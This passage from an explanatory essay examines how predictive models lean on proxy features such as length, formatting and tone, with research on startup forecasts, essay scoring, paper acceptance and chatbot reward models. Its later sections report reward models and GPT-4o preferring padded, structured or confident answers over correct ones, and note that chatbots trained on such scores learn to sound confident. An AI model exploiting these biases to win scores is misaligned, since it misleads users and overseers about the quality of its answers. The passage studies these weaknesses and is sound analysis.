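Company founders also write about themselves, often for investors. Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2024), in *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success*, collected the profiles of 20,172 young American companies from the end of 2015 on Crunchbase, an online directory of startups. They counted a company as successful if it raised money, was acquired or listed its shares in the next five years, and 36% did.

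| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The company's description of itself | .77 |
| Facts such as age, founders' degrees and earlier funding | .81 |
| Both | .83 |

The descriptions predicted success nearly as well as the facts did, but most of their predictive information was already in the facts. In a separate test on companies from a different period than the training data, the combined model had an AUC of .79.

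The label is a bigger problem than the accuracy. About 90% of the successes were funding rounds, so the model mainly predicts whether investors will put in more money. A description that persuades investors can help even a bad company raise money. The model recognised 80% of the companies that raised money, compared with 66% of those that found a buyer. *What Matters Most* (2025), a meta-analysis of startup prediction, found that funding history and industry best predicted the next funding round, while a company's structure and the quality of its investors mattered more for a final sale or listing.

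Maarouf and colleagues estimate that an investor who followed their model would earn a return of 723%. The same calculation gives a return of 403% for picking companies at random, because they assume that every success multiplies a company's value by about 15. Few investors who pick at random can expect to do so well, so the estimate is more useful for comparing models than for forecasting profit.

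Saruggia and Germano (2026), in *Predicting Startup Exit from Textual Descriptors*, tried to predict exits (sales or listings) for 7,419 startups over twenty years. Adjectives, jargon and buzzwords were associated with a higher chance of exit. Using text alone, their model had a recall of .59 and an F1 of .26. This implies a precision of about 17%, so about five in six of the companies it picked did not exit. If 15% of the companies exited, predicting an exit for all of them would also give an F1 of .26. F1 rose to .48 when the model used all the other features but not the language model's numerical summaries of the text.

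Hype words might attract buyers, but they might also be more common in fashionable industries and boom years, when more companies find buyers anyway, so a founder who adds buzzwords to her description may gain nothing. Length is also a proxy feature here, but in the opposite direction from Page's essays. Successful companies' descriptions on Crunchbase averaged 613 characters, compared with 694 for the others. Saruggia and Germano also found that excessively long statements went with a lower chance of exit.

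### Missing information or chance

There are two common explanations for the modest accuracy of all these predictions. One is that the data and methods are inadequate, and the other is that much of life is chance. Both are partly true, and a formula helps to separate them. Let Y be the outcome, X the data the model receives, f(X) its prediction, and Z every other relevant fact that was already true when the model made the prediction. The expected squared error is then the sum of three terms:

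E[Var(Y | X, Z)], the error due to chance,

E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)], the error due to missing information, and

E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²], the error due to imperfect learning.

Better algorithms and more training examples reduce only the error due to imperfect learning. Asking people better questions reduces the error due to missing information. Chance includes everything that is still undecided when the forecast is made, such as whom somebody will meet next year, so a forecaster can reduce it only by waiting.

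Imperfect learning probably caused only a small part of the error in the Dutch challenge. Very different methods got similar scores, combining the best models didn't help, and the register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people. The small American survey is weaker evidence on this point, because its models might well have improved with data from more families.

The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. This could be due to chance, or to important information missing from the data that all five models used. The registers certainly lacked some information, since they don't record whether people want children. The survey lacked something too, because adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from .63 to .68.

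The simulation gives a rough estimate of how much of each model's shortfall is due to luck, since F1 scores don't add up as neatly as squared errors. The best register model fell .41 short of a perfect F1, and simulated luck accounts for between .04 and .12 of that. The best survey model fell .24 short, and luck accounts for between .06 and .14. Missing information therefore seems to be the main problem for the registers. For the survey, which asked people what they wanted, chance may explain half of the shortfall or more, especially since the simulation left out separations and changes of mind.

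This suggests that a stronger language model would not predict births much better from the same registers. It might do better with information that tables can't easily hold, such as what people write about their plans.

### Which outcomes are easiest to predict

The most predictable outcomes often continue something already on record. In the American survey, the highest R² values were for whether a child's parents were married to each other (.63), the child's height (.62) and weight (.56), and household income (.53). Outcomes about parents had a median R² of .11, compared with .02 for outcomes about the teenagers, perhaps because adults' lives change less. Scales that combine several questions were more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R² of .06 compared with .02, since random errors in the answers partly cancel out.

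Events that institutions schedule are also easy to predict. When Liu and colleagues removed the dates from people's life records and shuffled the events, LifeSentence put about 96% of pairs of events back in the right order. It was very good at restoring missing school and military events, but much worse at restoring changes in relationships. Knowing the usual order of life events is of limited use for predicting how individuals differ, because nearly everyone leaves school before retiring, whether or not they divorce.

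A person's own writing is most useful for prediction when it states a plan, as the survey answers about children did, or when the outcome is a reader's reaction to the text. Page's teachers graded the same essays that his program scored, and investors can read a startup's description before they decide whether to fund it. It is much harder to predict from an essay what will happen years later, after events the writer knew nothing about.

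## Why a model learns length and formatting

A model can learn to score length in two ways. If the people who labelled the texts rewarded length itself, like a teacher who favours long essays, the model copies their bias. Even if the labels depend only on quality, a model that is poor at measuring quality from the text will rely partly on length, because better texts tend to be longer and length is easy to measure.

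Headings, bullet points and other formatting can affect a model's scores by the same routes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found signs of both routes in reward models, which score chatbot answers. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer or more structured while changing as little else as possible. People chose the more structured version about as often as the reward models did. In the training data, annotators had also chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. This points to the label route. But people chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%, which looks more like the reading route. The evidence is not conclusive, because the people in this test had not labelled the training data.

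### A worked example of the reading route

Suppose a fair teacher grades essays on quality alone. All variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality correlates .6 with the grade and .4 with length. The model can only estimate quality roughly from what the essay says, and this estimate, the content signal, correlates .5 with quality. Everything else that affects the signal, the grade and the length is unrelated noise.

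Quality is then the only thing that connects the other three variables, so the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with quality:

signal and grade: .5 × .6 = .30

length and grade: .4 × .6 = .24

signal and length: .5 × .4 = .20

When a regression has two standardised predictors, the weight on each one is its correlation with the label, minus the part that the other predictor already accounts for, divided by 1 minus the square of the correlation between the predictors:

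weight on the signal = (.30 − .24 × .20) / (1 − .20²) = .2625, or about .26

weight on length = (.24 − .30 × .20) / (1 − .20²) = .1875, or about .19

The teacher ignores length, but the model gives it nearly three quarters as much weight as the content signal. This weight is reasonable for ordinary essays. The signal misses much of what makes an essay good, so if two essays have the same signal, the longer one is more likely to be good. Adding length raises the correlation between predictions and grades from .30 to .35 and, by the bell-curve formula, pairwise accuracy from 59.7% to 61.4%.

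Suppose a student pads her essay by two standard deviations of length, without changing its quality or the content signal. Her predicted grade rises by 2 × .1875 = .375 standard deviations, although the teacher's grade would stay the same. This is a large change because the model's predictions vary much less than real grades do. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the padding moves an average essay's predicted grade above about 86% of the others. The student would have to raise her essay's quality by almost 2.9 standard deviations to gain as much at the same length, because the content signal reflects so little of the improvement.

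So for an improvement of less than two percentage points in pairwise accuracy, the developer gets a model that anyone can fool by padding.

### What better reading can fix

If the signal measured quality perfectly, its correlations with the grade and with length would be .60 and .40. The weight on length would then be

(.24 − .60 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = 0.

Longer essays would still get better grades on average, but length would no longer give the model any information beyond what it already had from the content.

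The table shows what happens as the model gets better at reading. In the last column, a biased teacher raises the grade by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length, whatever the quality. The weight on the signal is the same for both teachers.

| Correlation of the signal with quality | Weight on the signal | Weight on length, fair teacher | Weight on length, biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
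| 0 | 0 | .24 | .44 |
| .5 | .26 | .19 | .39 |
| .8 | .45 | .10 | .30 |
| .9 | .52 | .05 | .25 |
| 1 | .60 | 0 | .20 |

A model may rely on length because it reads poorly or because its training labels favor length. Better reading reduces only the first problem. A model that reads perfectly still reproduces all the bias in its labels, and only different labels can remove it. Developers can roughly tell the two causes apart by training stronger models on the same labels. If those models rely on length less and less, poor reading was probably the main cause. If their reliance levels off well above zero, the labels are the more likely cause.

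Adding training essays doesn't by itself remove the weight on length. It makes the estimate of that weight more precise, but the estimate settles at .19. More data can reduce the weight only if it also helps the model measure content more accurately.

Statisticians call this problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, so they correlate at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the relationship (−.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a correlation of .33, because the ratings measure temperature poorly. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time, even after controlling for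 the heat ratings. Larger samples make such false findings more common because they make the remaining correlation easier to detect.

In the grading example, quality corresponds to temperature, the content signal to the heat ratings, and length to ice cream. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false findings were most common when measurement was moderately good. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, show that this pattern arises from assuming that both predictors are equally unreliable. But a program counts words exactly, and they prove that when one predictor is measured exactly, the false relationship shrinks steadily as measurement of the hidden cause improves. Improving a poor content signal would therefore not make things worse here.

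### Features that are easy to extract

The regression gives length only as much weight as its correlations justify. Neural networks can give an easy feature more weight than that.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data that resembles the training data but fails on data that differs systematically from it. To demonstrate this, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training data was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. It had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape, and both rules fit the training data.

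The same thing happens with text. BERT, an early language model, did better than chance on a test of reasoning about arguments by detecting words such as "not". Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, speakers' tendency to save themselves work. The usual training objective for classifiers partly explains it. Once a simple feature gives the right answer on most examples, training has little error left to correct, so the model may never learn the harder feature. Larger datasets usually don't solve this, because they contain the same correlations.

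How easy a feature is to extract can matter as much as how well it predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these availability and predictivity. They made artificial data with a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a less accurate shortcut feature. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up, so that it caused larger differences in the input. Then they compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible classifier would. They needed this baseline because the two features were correlated, and even the best classifier should rely on the shortcut to some extent, just as the grading model should use length.

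Linear models relied on the shortcut by close to the ideal amount. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied on it too much, and deeper networks more so. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Hermann and colleagues also prove, using several approximations, that a standard type of wide, two-layer nonlinear network is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, while a linear one is not.

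Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain how the imbalance develops during training. For very wide networks, the error that remains along a given feature after training time t is proportional to

e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network and its data favour that feature. If λ is ten times larger for length than for the strength of an argument, then by the time training has removed 99% of the error along length, 63% of the error along the strength of the argument remains. Lim and colleagues show that λ tends to be larger for features shared by most of the training examples. In one of their image datasets, 95% of the waterbirds are in front of water, so the background has a large λ.

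Lim et al. also show that such features keep more influence after training, even in a linear network. This is consistent with Hermann's finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because Lim's result describes the linear function that fits the training data best. A linear network can therefore rely on a shortcut for the same reason the regression relies on length, without relying on it more than the data justify.

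These experiments used images and artificial data, so they don't show how much extra weight a language model gives to length. Some evidence suggests that length is highly available to such models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reduced the effect of length on the scores of five reward models by removing a single direction from each model's activations. A feature that a model represents so simply is easy for it to use. The strength of an argument is probably much harder to judge, since the model has to work out what the argument claims and whether the reasons support it.

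### The case that length is partly legitimate

A more complete answer is usually longer. If someone asks how to repair a bicycle tyre, an answer with every step is more useful than one that leaves out half of them, and a numbered list may make the steps easier to follow. A model that ignored everything correlated with length would fail to measure much of what makes such answers good.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, therefore propose splitting the quality of an answer into two parts:

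quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds given the question. Longer answers tend to have more information mass, and Hu and colleagues argue that this is the main reason longer answers win comparisons.

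Researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write several versions of its answers and judge them against its ordinary ones. Versions that repeated the same answer three times, tripling the length without adding information, won less than half the time. Versions full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so GPT-4 was not simply choosing the longer text. Human judges also preferred detail, choosing detailed versions over the ordinary answers 62% of the time and concise versions only 11% of the time. When the researchers compared each version with a reference answer of similar length, these figures became 56% and 30%. Much of the difference between the versions was therefore associated with length.

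A preference for longer answers can be a preference for what they contain, but the experiments don't establish how much of it is. Repeating an answer three times is obvious padding, so a judge that rejects it could still reward subtler padding. Some of the human preference may also come from taking length as a sign of effort or expertise. And more information is not always better, but information mass doesn't measure how much of it the reader needs. One question in the study was whether a particular tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of well over 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one because the question didn't need so much discussion.

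### When using length is an error

A model meant to measure quality makes an error if it scores a text higher for being longer when the content is the same. A correlation between scores and length does not prove that the model makes this error. In the grading example, better essays tend to be longer, so a perfect measure of quality would correlate .40 with length. The flawed model's scores correlate .68 with length. A model whose scores had no correlation with length would also be wrong, because it would undervalue long essays that deserve high grades.

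It can be hard to change a text's length without changing its content, because extra words nearly always add something, if only an example or a clearer explanation. Fein and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using school mathematics, where an answer is correct or incorrect however long it is. By their standard, making a correct answer wordier should not change how often the model scores it above an incorrect one, though scores may still be related to length.

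By this standard, penalising length is an error too. Several newer reward models in their study chose correct answers less often when those answers were wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for length, and the regression formula suggests how this can go too far. If the selection brings the correlation between length and grade down to zero but leaves the other two correlations at .30 and .20, the weight on length becomes

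(0 − .30 × .20) / (1 − .20²) = −.0625.

The model now gives long essays lower scores because, in its training data, a long essay with a good content signal gets a lower grade than a short one with the same signal.

A user who only wants to forecast grades or votes has less reason to object to a model that uses length. If readers of a forum vote for longer posts, a forecast should reflect that. Even if they don't, length can improve predictions for ordinary posts. But the forecast will lose accuracy if authors start padding their posts to raise it.

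## Length and style in scores for essays, research papers and chatbot answers

Researchers can compare how strongly human scores and model scores correlate with length on the same texts to find out whether the correlation in the model's scores comes from the human labels or from the model itself. A model that imitates human scores will reproduce their correlation with length. If its scores correlate with length more strongly than the human scores do, the model is probably strengthening the correlation. The answer varies between kinds of text, and even between collections of the same kind.

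### Essays

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five language models score essays without any training on human scores. They compared word counts with the scores from the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, on three sets of essays. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. DREsS and ELLIPSE focus on English learners and have separate scores for qualities such as organization and grammar.

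| Essays | Correlation of human scores with length | Correlation of Llama's scores with length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | .71 | .47 |
| DREsS | .37 | .39 |
| ELLIPSE | .18 | .33 |

The ASAP 2.0 figures don't establish Kucia and colleagues' conclusion that the model avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. The better essays may be longer, and a model's scores can correlate less with length just because they are less accurate.

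The published figures allow a rough check. The measure of agreement in the study is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It equals

2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. When Llama had the full marking guidelines, kappa was .60. The standard deviations were 1.01 for the human scores and .91 for Llama's, and the averages differed by .05. This makes r about .60.

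Length alone would match the human scores better than Llama did, with a correlation of .71 against .60. Llama's scores follow length less closely than the human scores do because they follow the human scores only loosely, and there is no sign that the model corrects for length. If Llama's scores were the human scores plus random errors unrelated to length, their correlation with length would be .71 × .60, or about .43, which is slightly lower than the actual .47.

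The model's correlation with length was about equal to the human figure on DREsS and nearly twice as high on ELLIPSE. Random errors would have lowered it on these two sets as well. The ASAP 2.0 labels are already associated with length, while on ELLIPSE the model strengthens the association. That is hard to justify, because the ELLIPSE scores measure cohesion, grammar, vocabulary and similar qualities, and a longer essay isn't necessarily more grammatical.

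Llama also scored essays lower than the human raters did for grammar and for conventions such as punctuation, by about a point on average on ELLIPSE's five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating this kind of error from a small number of essays with human scores and correcting for it. Adding the same amount to every score would correct the average but would not change the scores' correlation with length.

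### Repeated and padded answers

A more direct test is to lengthen a text without adding content and see whether the score rises. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports that early scoring programs gave higher scores to essays with repeated sentences or paragraphs. Newer neural networks had the same weakness. In a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi, pasting a second copy of the whole response raised the average score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

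Walsh and Ivan tested a system that scores answers to a test of personal and professional skills. Students read or watch a scenario, such as a quarrel between two project leaders, and write what they would do. A language model identifies relevant behaviour in the answer, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression then combines these findings into a score from 1 to 5, using weights fitted to human ratings. The researchers added different kinds of text to 545 answers and scored them again.

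| Text added to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Copying the answer lowered the score a little. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but had no effect on the score. The stock sentence raised the average by .17, probably because it describes behaviour that the system rewards. A student could exploit this small weakness by memorising such a sentence and adding it to every answer, but the weakness concerns content more than length.

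Style had little effect on the scores. Randomly changing up to 30% of the characters, which makes a sentence barely legible, hardly altered them. Rewriting the answers in simpler or more complex language had a small but fairly steady effect, with the average score rising from 2.89 at a third-grade reading level to 3.22 at a thirteenth-grade level. Some of that difference may come from lost content, because the simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter than the originals.

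The system also penalised answers to the wrong question, which critics had found Page's program failed to do. Answers averaged 1.69 when the researchers moved them to a question about a different skill and 2.38 when the new question was about the same skill, so a good answer to the wrong question still earned some credit.

This is good evidence that a scoring system can resist padding, but it covers only one system and very short answers. The design probably helped, since repeating an answer adds no new behaviour for the language model to find. A model that reads a long essay and gives it a single score could react differently. Both authors work for the company that runs the test, so an independent replication would be useful.

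### Research abstracts

British universities submit research to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which experts score each item from 1 to 4. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,277 journal articles from the 2021 assessment. Three ChatGPT models had scored the articles on the same scale from their titles and abstracts alone. The researchers averaged the three scores for each article and calculated rank correlations between these averages and features of the abstracts.

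They could not obtain the experts' scores for individual articles, because the REF had destroyed them and published only the spread of scores for each department. They therefore gave each article its department's average. They also had individual scores for 500 articles in each of six fields, but these were Thelwall's own estimates. The table gives the correlations with average sentence length for these six samples.

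| Field | ChatGPT's scores | Thelwall's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | .306 | .150 |
| Allied health professions | .239 | .077 |
| Public health | .233 | .071 |
| Psychology | .208 | .075 |
| Agriculture | .188 | .055 |
| Biological sciences | .030 | −.005 |

In all six fields, ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with sentence length than the human scores did. The same was true of the full set of 9,602 clinical medicine articles, where the correlations were .266 for ChatGPT and .039 for the departmental averages. The second comparison exaggerates the gap, because a departmental average can't reflect differences between articles from the same department.

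One person's estimates also contain more random error than an average of many ChatGPT scores, which lowers their correlation with any other measure. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because correcting for random error would raise .150 to .306 only if the reliability of the estimates were as low as .24. In the other five fields, the reliability would have to be even lower. A more serious limitation is that one expert's taste may differ from the REF panels'.

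Nobody trained these models on REF scores, so any tendency to score long sentences higher must come from their general training. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that the models may have been trained on many poor, plainly written manuscripts and learned to associate plain writing with weak research. However, they did not test whether long sentences cause higher scores. Abstracts with long sentences may also describe more complicated methods, and ChatGPT may be responding to those. Rewriting the same abstracts with shorter sentences and scoring them again would separate the two explanations.

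The relation between the length of the whole abstract and its ChatGPT score depends on the field. Longer abstracts tended to get higher scores in 22 of the 34 fields, including history (.218) and philosophy (.214), but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine (−.311). Applying the same length penalty to every field would therefore make scores in clinical medicine depend even more on length. Medical journals often require abstracts with fixed headings and strict word limits, so a short abstract in medicine may be a sign of a particular kind of journal.

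According to Kousha and Thelwall's summary, a 2016 study by Sienkiewicz and Altmann analysed 4.3 million papers from over 1,500 journals and found that papers with longer abstracts got more citations in almost all of the journals. Abstract length therefore probably predicts some of the labels for the citation judge that Tong and colleagues trained, which strengthens the case for comparing the judge with a length-only baseline. Longer abstracts may not cause the extra citations, though. In a 2025 randomised trial, they did not necessarily get more attention from readers.

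### The appearance of a paper

A model can predict to some extent whether a paper will be accepted without using its text. In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) trained a neural network to separate good computer vision papers from bad ones by their appearance. He arranged the first eight pages of each paper in a grid and shrank the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. Each page was 56 pixels wide, which is far too small for the text to be legible.

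The network trained on papers from 2013 to 2017 and correctly classified 92% of those from 2018. Labeling every paper "good" would have been correct about 80% of the time, because the test set had 978 good papers and 247 bad ones. By setting a higher threshold for rejection, Huang could reject half the bad papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the good ones.

The labels make this result less impressive. Huang had no access to rejected papers, so he used papers from workshops held alongside the main conferences as his "bad" examples. Some had never been submitted to the main conference, and others had also appeared there. The network may therefore have learned what workshop papers look like. Maps of the regions that influenced its decisions highlighted partly empty last pages and the absence of a figure on the first page. When Huang gave it his own paper, which had an unfilled page,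 it estimated a 97.4% chance that the paper was bad.

His experiment also included a clear case of leakage. The published versions had a header that differed between conferences and workshops. When he left it in, the network classified every training and test paper correctly, even though the header was tiny in the shrunken images.

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) used real decisions from the machine learning conference ICLR and removed such clues much more carefully. They deleted authors' names, headers and references, and used versions from before accepted papers were given their final formatting. Half the papers had been accepted, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Their best model, which took images of the pages as input, was 68% accurate.

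Part of the remaining error is due to chance in the acceptance decisions. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. From these results, Konan and colleagues estimate that the best possible accuracy on balanced data is roughly 80%. Their model was good at recognising the papers with the highest and lowest review ratings but close to guessing on those in the middle.

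Models given images of the pages were more accurate than models given only the text, and shrinking a whole paper into one image reduced accuracy only slightly. Appearance therefore seems to matter, for several possible reasons. The text versions left out the figures, which can contain real evidence. Careful researchers may produce both better experiments and neater pages, and reviewers may also reward neatness itself. In some of the ICLR papers, coloured text marked revisions made in response to reviewers. If authors with a good chance of acceptance revised more, the colour would have given the image models a clue that the text models lacked.

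A second dataset, built from papers on the preprint site arXiv, gave 77% accuracy, but with weaker labels. A paper counted as rejected if it used a conference's template but did not appear in the conference's proceedings. The accepted papers were often versions uploaded after review, so reviewers' advice may have improved them and made them easier to recognise as accepted than the versions the reviewers first saw.

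### Wikipedia articles and web pages

Length once predicted the quality of Wikipedia articles well. Editors give "featured" status to the best articles, which must be well written, comprehensive, well researched and neutral. In *Size Matters*, Blumenstock (2008) tried to identify these articles by word count alone and reported that this worked significantly better than more complex methods. He compared all the featured articles with 9,513 random ones, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study.

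Length is partly a legitimate sign of quality in this case, because an article can't be comprehensive in two paragraphs. But the comparison was also easy, because most random Wikipedia articles are short. A rule that calls every article of more than 2,000 words "featured" will therefore make few mistakes, but it can't separate a featured article from an ordinary one of the same length, and an editor could satisfy it by padding.

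Developers of language models face a similar problem when they choose web pages for training, since they can't read billions of pages. For GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, OpenAI trained a filter to recognise pages similar to a reference collection. The collection included Wikipedia, books, and pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit votes helped determine which pages served as examples of good writing.

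In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues built a copy of this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter tended to favour articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources. The bias probably came mostly from the labels. If the reference collection contains little writing from small rural towns, even an excellent classifier will learn that such writing is unusual and give it a low score.

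### Chatbot answers

Developers use preference models to train chatbots and compare them. To build one, a developer collects questions with two answers each and asks people which answer they prefer. The model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability that people prefer one to the other, by the same formula as for pairs of forum posts. Training minimises the average of

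−ln P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one).

If the model scores the chosen answer half a point above the rejected one, P is 62% and the loss is .47. If the gap is two points, P is 88% and the loss is .13. Training therefore widens the gap wherever some feature of the answers makes that possible.

A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the model's choices. Take the 65.5% preference for structured answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in the reward models' training data. Suppose a model can detect nothing else about the answers and adds a bonus b for structure. Training will set b so that

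1 / (1 + e^−b) = .655, which gives b = ln(.655 / .345) ≈ .64.

The model's estimated probability is then correct. But when the model has to choose between answers, it picks the one with the higher score, so if two answers are otherwise equal, it will pick the structured one every time rather than 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the corresponding figure was 54.4%, so the bonus would be only .18, but it would still decide every pair that was otherwise equal.

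Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models on pairs of answers matched as closely as they could manage. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which version was better.

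Four reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs on average. People usually chose it too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon, they differed in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across five features, including flattery and vagueness, they differed in 39.4% of pairs.

The models' preferences about length also often differed from people's, and the training labels don't seem to explain the difference. Length had about the same correlation with annotators' choices in the training data as with people's choices in the test. This is further evidence that the preference for length arises in the models themselves.

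These features matter less often in practice than in the tests. Two ordinary answers usually differ in accuracy or completeness, and a bonus of .18 will rarely outweigh a large difference in either. The features matter most when the answers are close in quality or when someone adds them deliberately.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduced *PreferenceHack*, a test of whether length, format or tone can outweigh correctness when a model judges answers. The test uses pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In some pairs, a language model lengthened the incorrect answer while keeping its errors. In others, the incorrect answer was turned into a list or given a more positive tone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged 920 pairs of each kind.

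| Change to the incorrect answer | Share of pairs in which GPT-4o chose the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Longer | 3.9% |
| Structured as a list | 48.0% |
| More positive in tone | 92.4% |

GPT-4o chose the longer, incorrect answer about 96% of the time. The study doesn't report how often it chose correctly between the original answers, so the exact effect of length is unknown. But its 92.4% accuracy when only the tone had changed suggests it could usually recognise the correct answer. The result also comes from one older model, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

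Length can affect older and newer reward models in opposite ways. Fein and colleagues tested five models on mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer of about 184 words with either a short correct answer (171 words on average) or a long one (477 words on average). The oldest model, released in 2023 and based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was long. It seems to have been choosing the longer text rather than the correct one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long.

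The five models' scores also depended on other features of style. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. This is a problem because a chatbot trained on such scores will learn to sound confident. Scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about .1 in size, but some were between .2 and .4.

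A model's apparent preference for length can depend on how researchers measure it. On a broad set of questions, the DeBERTa model's scores had a rank correlation of .61 with length. One of the newer models still had a correlation of .27, although it belonged to the group that tended to penalise wordy answers in mathematics. These results can be compatible because longer answers to general questions are often more complete. A developer who looked only at the correlation might add a penalty for length and worsen the model's errors in mathematics.

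## Testing whether a model relies on a proxy feature

Better texts are often longer, so a model's scores can correlate with length even if the model doesn't rely on it. It makes sense to start with a length-only baseline, which takes a few minutes, and then sort the existing test pairs by length. Editing texts and inspecting the model's internal activations take more work. Most of the examples here concern length, but the same tests work for headings, jargon and other countable features.

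### The length-only baseline

A length-only baseline is a predictor that uses only the length of each text. If the task is to compare two texts, the baseline can be a rule that picks the longer one. If the task is to predict a score, it is usually a curve fitted to the lengths and labels of the training texts.

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, compared four small language models with a baseline that scored essays by length alone. A school could run any of the models on one cheap graphics card, without sending pupils' work to an outside company. The models scored 1,199 essays on eight writing tasks, with no human scores to learn from. They gave each essay either one overall mark or separate marks for traits such as organization, which the researchers averaged and rescaled. The baseline gave the shortest essay on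 each task the lowest possible score, the longest the highest, and the others scores in proportion to their length.

The measure of agreement with human scores was again quadratic weighted kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement), which counts a two-point error four times as much as a one-point error. The table gives the average kappa over the eight tasks.

| Scorer | One overall mark | Trait marks, rescaled |
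|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | .056 | .195 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | .162 | .353 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | .229 | .331 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | .217 | .388 |

The length-only baseline reached .523, and two human raters agreed with each other at .769. The baseline used the shortest and longest essays in the test to set its scale, and the rescaled marks used the worst and best, so comparing the two is fair. The models are very small, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

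The models did worse than a word count, so they were not simply counting words. In eleven of twelve configurations, their scores rose less with length than the human scores did. For example, when the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave one overall mark, it scored the shortest quarter of the essays too high by 22% of the score range and the longest quarter too low by 7%. This is evidence against the models rewarding length more than people do, but it doesn't show that they penalize length, because a model that gave every essay the same mark would produce a similar pattern.

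The baseline measures how well length predicts the labels, not how much a model uses length. A model that loses to it can still contain information that length lacks. The ASAP 2.0 essays that Kucia and colleagues studied are an example. With the earlier correlations (.60 between Llama's scores and the human ones, .71 between human scores and length, .47 between Llama's scores and length), the correlation between Llama's scores and the human scores among essays of the same length is roughly

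(.60 − .71 × .47) / √((1 − .71²)(1 − .47²)) ≈ .43.

Predictions from a regression on both length and Llama's scores would correlate .77 with the human scores, compared with .71 for length alone, so Llama's scores added some predictive information beyond length. This calculation assumes straight-line relationships, and a developer with the full data should also try fitting a curve for length.

### Conflict pairs

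A model that beats the baseline may still rely heavily on length. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test pairs, and the better text is longer in 640 of them. The other 360 are conflict pairs, in which the better text is shorter.

| Pairs | Number | Model is right | Length-only baseline is right |
|---|---|---|---|
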